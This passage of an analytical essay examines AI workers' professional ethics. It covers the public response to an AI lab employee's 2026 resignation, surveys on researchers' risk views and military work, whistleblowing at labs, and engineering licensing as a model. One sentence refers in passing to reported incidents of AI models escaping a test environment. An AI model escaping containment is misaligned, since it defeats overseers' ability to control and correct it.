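*AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) reports that dozens of politicians in several countries called for new safety rules after Coxon resigned. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence. A few weeks later, Bengio, Altman and Amodei spoke at the UN Security Council about the recent incidents.

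The Trump administration was much less receptive. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause", because China would not. A backlash against people who warn about AI followed within weeks. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups promoted it, and that its arguments had gained influence in the White House. Johnston, who campaigns for AI safety, acknowledges that his own side is also well funded and deserves scrutiny. By early December, no government appeared to have a working system for pacing AI development across countries.

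Comparing Coxon's resignation with earlier ones helps separate his influence from that of events. Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his post drew about a million views in its first two days. Coxon's passed 100 million within days, although he was more junior than Leike and his complaint was less specific. Lichtenberg, who reports these figures in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), attributes much of the difference to timing. By September most Americans opposed having a data centre built near them, so a warning about AI companies reached a public that already distrusted them. He adds that a claim can spread simply because people keep seeing others repeat it, so a large audience is not evidence that the claim is true.

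In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) gives more weight to the Hugging Face incident and to OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics, one of which the company announced on the day Coxon resigned. He compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and says those events dried the ground out.

Leike did much the same thing two years earlier with far less effect, which supports both explanations. But the incidents had been public for about seven weeks when Coxon resigned, and they had not caused an outcry on this scale. Most people find it hard to judge a report about models escaping a test environment, and much easier to understand a man who gives up his shares because he is afraid of what he was building. The incidents and the public mood probably explain most of the political response, and Coxon's resignation probably explains its timing.

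## What surveys and interviews show about AI workers' professional identity

Jacob Coxon, Alex Turner and David Robinson resigned and explained why in public. Most AI workers never do, so surveys and interviews are the best evidence of what they think a decent member of their occupation should do. Most accept responsibility for what they build, and most object to weapons that kill without human control. They agree much less about extreme risks, and many would carry out an instruction that troubled them.

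Most of the figures come from five surveys. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, surveyed staff of AI companies about working for the Pentagon. The research organisation RAND later asked software engineers similar questions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers who had recently published AI papers, and *A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) surveyed developers around San Francisco.

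| Survey | Carried out | Who answered | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019 | Conference authors, mostly academic | 524 | 17% |
| Aiken and colleagues | 2019 | AI professionals at US companies | 160 | 1.4% |
| RAND | 2021 | Software engineers, including some at defence contractors | 1,178 | 1.1% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Authors of AI papers, 77% at universities or research organisations | 4,260 | 7.6% began it; 4.3% counted |
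| Miklian and Hoelscher | Mid-2024 | Bay Area developers, 60% at large firms | 421 | Not given |

None of these surveys gives separate results for the leading labs, and all of them predate the security incidents of 2026.

### Views on risk

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what worried them most about AI and sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Only 3.4% named existential risk, and 4% named alignment and control. Overall, 87% of the researchers thought AI's benefits equaled or outweighed its risks.

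The results of a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts seem very different. The group asked 1,321 AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

The two results are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as forecasters and hides their uncertainty. But asking for a single worry doesn't show how seriously people take their second and third. A 5% chance of extinction would justify great caution, even from people who rarely think about it.

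Experts don't agree on the main AI risks, even when they can choose several. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked their three main concerns from a list of 24. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities.

Familiarity with AI safety may explain some of the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts who knew least about it were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This could be because reading about safety makes people worry, or because people who are already worried read more about it. If reading has an effect, a lab that hires from outside the safety community could change recruits' views by teaching them about safety.

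Researchers agree more about responsibility. Two-thirds of respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey thought that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects. Support for safety work was also growing before the current labs became famous. In 2016, 47% of machine-learning researchers surveyed wanted the field to prioritize AI safety more. Zhang and colleagues found 68% in 2019, though they defined safety more broadly.

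### Military work

In 2019, researchers' opinions of military AI depended heavily on its purpose. Zhang and colleagues found that 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, while 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. They also found that 59% supported Google's decision to leave Project Maven and 9% opposed it.

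Among respondents, 31% said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. This probably overstates how many would. If nobody who ignored the survey would have done the same, the share falls to about 5% of everyone contacted. Threatening to resign is also much easier than resigning. Only about a dozen people left Google over Project Maven, though many staff may not have regarded it as weapons work.

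Company staff seemed less hostile when CSET asked about Pentagon-funded AI projects in general. CSET reported that 38% felt positive about working on one, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative. The survey had 160 responses, so even a perfectly random sample would have a margin of error of about 7 or 8 percentage points. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, which compares this survey with RAND's, notes that 59% considered causing harm the most convincing reason to refuse. In an experiment within the survey, people were more comfortable with humanitarian projects than with battlefield ones. RAND found that 71% of its respondents were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, but most accepted a wide range of other military uses.

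All three surveys suggest that AI workers object to particular uses more than to the military as a customer. In 2026 Anthropic worked for the Pentagon but refused two uses, a position that fits these opinions better than Google staff's demand that their company refuse all classified work.

No newer survey appears to have repeated these questions with AI workers, so it is hard to tell how opinion has changed. In 2024 O'Donovan and colleagues found much less enthusiasm for government spending on military AI than on AI for health or education. In February 2026 Google and OpenAI staff backed Anthropic. Unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft wrote a similar letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). Some workers clearly still object to autonomous weapons, but petitions are a poor guide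 to how many do, because they record only those who agree and are willing to sign.

### From objection to refusal

Ordinary developers often comply with instructions they dislike. More than half of those surveyed by Miklian and Hoelscher had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. When asked what they would do under pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that could also be used to watch citizens, 74% said they would still build it, while 26% said they would refuse or take the matter further.

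The example is ambiguous, since a reasonable engineer might build a useful security feature despite the risk of abuse. But people tend to exaggerate their courage in surveys, so the true share who would resist may be below 26%. Miklian and Hoelscher suggest that developers comply because they fear for their jobs, feel a duty to their employer, or believe somebody else would do the work anyway.

For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns in software engineering. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not get their concerns resolved, because their jobs were insecure or their company's incentives worked against a solution. *It's about power* concludes that engineers need collective power to fix ethical problems as well as training to recognise them.

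*The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they had some authority to intervene but often did not realise how many ethical decisions they were making. For instance, a developer may see the choice of which errors a test should count as purely technical.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found that workers responsible for bringing AI ethics into product development struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches, and to justify work whose results were hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke the relationships they depended on. They therefore took a considerable personal risk when they raised a problem, especially if they came from marginalised groups. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), practitioners described "ethical fatigue", the strain of caring about ethics when, as one put it, "it always takes a back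 seat to delivery".

This work is increasingly part of the job. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners published up to August 2025. In the earlier studies, any testing for unfair bias was done by individual enthusiasts, and some developers discovered biases only by chance. Studies from 2023 onwards describe specialised jobs and regular testing procedures. At some companies, good documentation counts towards staff performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

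A practice is more likely to outlast its first advocates once it is part of someone's job description. But practitioners worry that documentation will become a box-ticking exercise, and the review found that many still lack training and support from their organisations. Most of the studies rely on interviews, with an average of 27 people, and only two used controlled experiments. The studies mainly concern matters such as fairness, transparency and documentation. A company can often correct an unfair model without delaying its launch, so progress there may not carry over to tests that could delay a lab's main product.

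### Speaking up inside the labs

Nobody appears to have published a proper survey of whether staff at the leading labs feel able to raise concerns. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, has developed one with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The anonymous survey covers barriers to speaking up and how companies handle concerns, but no results seem to be available yet.

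Most of the evidence comes from campaigners. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former lab staff. Many did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One interviewee expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Such consequences are hard to prove, so laws against retaliation may do little to reassure this person.

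Anonymous disclosure has become common. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* counts 30 selected cases between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety. Those 30 outnumber all the named cases it documented over nearly a decade. Fear of retaliation is one explanation, but staff may also have had more to disclose, and recent cases are easier to find.

AIWI examined six named cases. In each, the person tried internal channels before going outside the company, and the company changed something afterwards. Complaints that achieve nothing are less likely to become well known, so these cases are limited evidence that speaking up works. Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and concluded that whistleblowing programmes work better when they offer rewards, protection, anonymity and advice. Advice could matter a good deal at an AI lab, where an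 employee may be unsure whether a worrying test result is reportable.

### Bargaining power when AI writes the code

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Haydn Belfield attributed activists' early success to a coherent shared culture and to the scarcity of AI talent. The surveys only partly support the first explanation. Shared opposition to autonomous weapons is strong enough to organise around, but opinion on extreme risks is much more divided.

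His second point needs updating, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. An employee's bargaining power depends on how much work the company would lose before somebody else could take over. Suppose an engineer completes one task a week and takes 20 weeks to replace. If she quits, the company loses 20 tasks. With AI agents she completes five a week, but a colleague can take over her agents within two weeks, so the company loses only ten. A researcher who decides which experiments to run might also become five times as productive but still take 20 weeks to replace. If she quit, the company would lose the equivalent of 100 tasks.

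With these invented numbers, AI halves the engineer's leverage and multiplies the researcher's by five. The high pay of leading researchers suggests that companies still find their judgement hard to replace. There is some evidence of growing insecurity among ordinary developers. Krzywdzinski (2026), in *What do software developers think about the automation of their work*, found that most developers in a large international survey remained cautiously optimistic about their job prospects, but those in highly automated workplaces were significantly more worried.

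Belfield's argument therefore probably still holds for a small group of researchers, and less and less for everyone else. Safety staff now need these researchers' support even more than before. If AI learns to choose experiments well, these researchers will lose their leverage too.

### What licensed engineers have

Licensed engineers depend less on scarcity because the law gives their refusal some force. Each US state licenses engineers, usually requiring an approved degree, several years' experience and passes in two exams. A licensed engineer must approve the plans for many public structures. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics puts public safety first. If a manager overrules an engineer in a way that endangers life, the code requires the engineer to notify the employer and any other appropriate authority.

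State boards can discipline engineers who fail in their duties. After walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981, killing 114 people, Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers responsible for the design.

Licensing engineers partly addresses the worry that somebody else will do the work anyway. If an engineer refuses to approve an unsafe bridge, her manager has to find another licensed engineer, who would risk losing their licence by approving it. When a safety researcher objects to releasing a model, managers can usually release it without her approval, and because safety researchers are not licensed, a colleague can take over her work without that risk.

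AI research has codes of ethics but none of these legal supports. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has a code, but Miklian and Hoelscher describe its enforcement as weak. Nobody needs to belong to the ACM to train a model, so expulsion would not end a career. Conferences have slightly more power. NeurIPS began in 2020 to require statements about the impact of research, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds, according to Zhang and colleagues. But a conference can only refuse to publish a paper, and labs don't need its permission to release a model.

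A code of ethics seems to change little unless it is enforced. In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested the ACM code with 63 students and 105 professional developers, who read short accounts of ethical problems at work and chose what to do. Those told to consider the code decided no differently from those who were not. A 2010 analysis by Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño, which combined decades of research on ethics at work, found that merely having a code had no detectable effect on unethical choices, but enforcing one was associated with fewer of them. Companies that enforce their codes may also be better run in other ways, which could explain part of that association.

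Studies of AI practitioners fit this pattern. Deng and colleagues found that companies in finance, healthcare and human resources often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided the expertise to do it, so the testing stayed improvised. European practitioners often traced their awareness of privacy to the EU's data protection law, which regulators can enforce with large fines.

Engineering licensing would be difficult to copy in AI. Most American engineers have no licence, partly because many states exempt those who work on their own employer's products, and a similar exemption would cover nearly everyone at an AI lab. Another difficulty is that engineering boards can compare a design with established standards, while nobody yet has a reliable test for whether a powerful model is safe. An AI board could still punish someone who signed off on a safety test that never took place,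 though it could not fairly punish someone for not foreseeing a new kind of failure.
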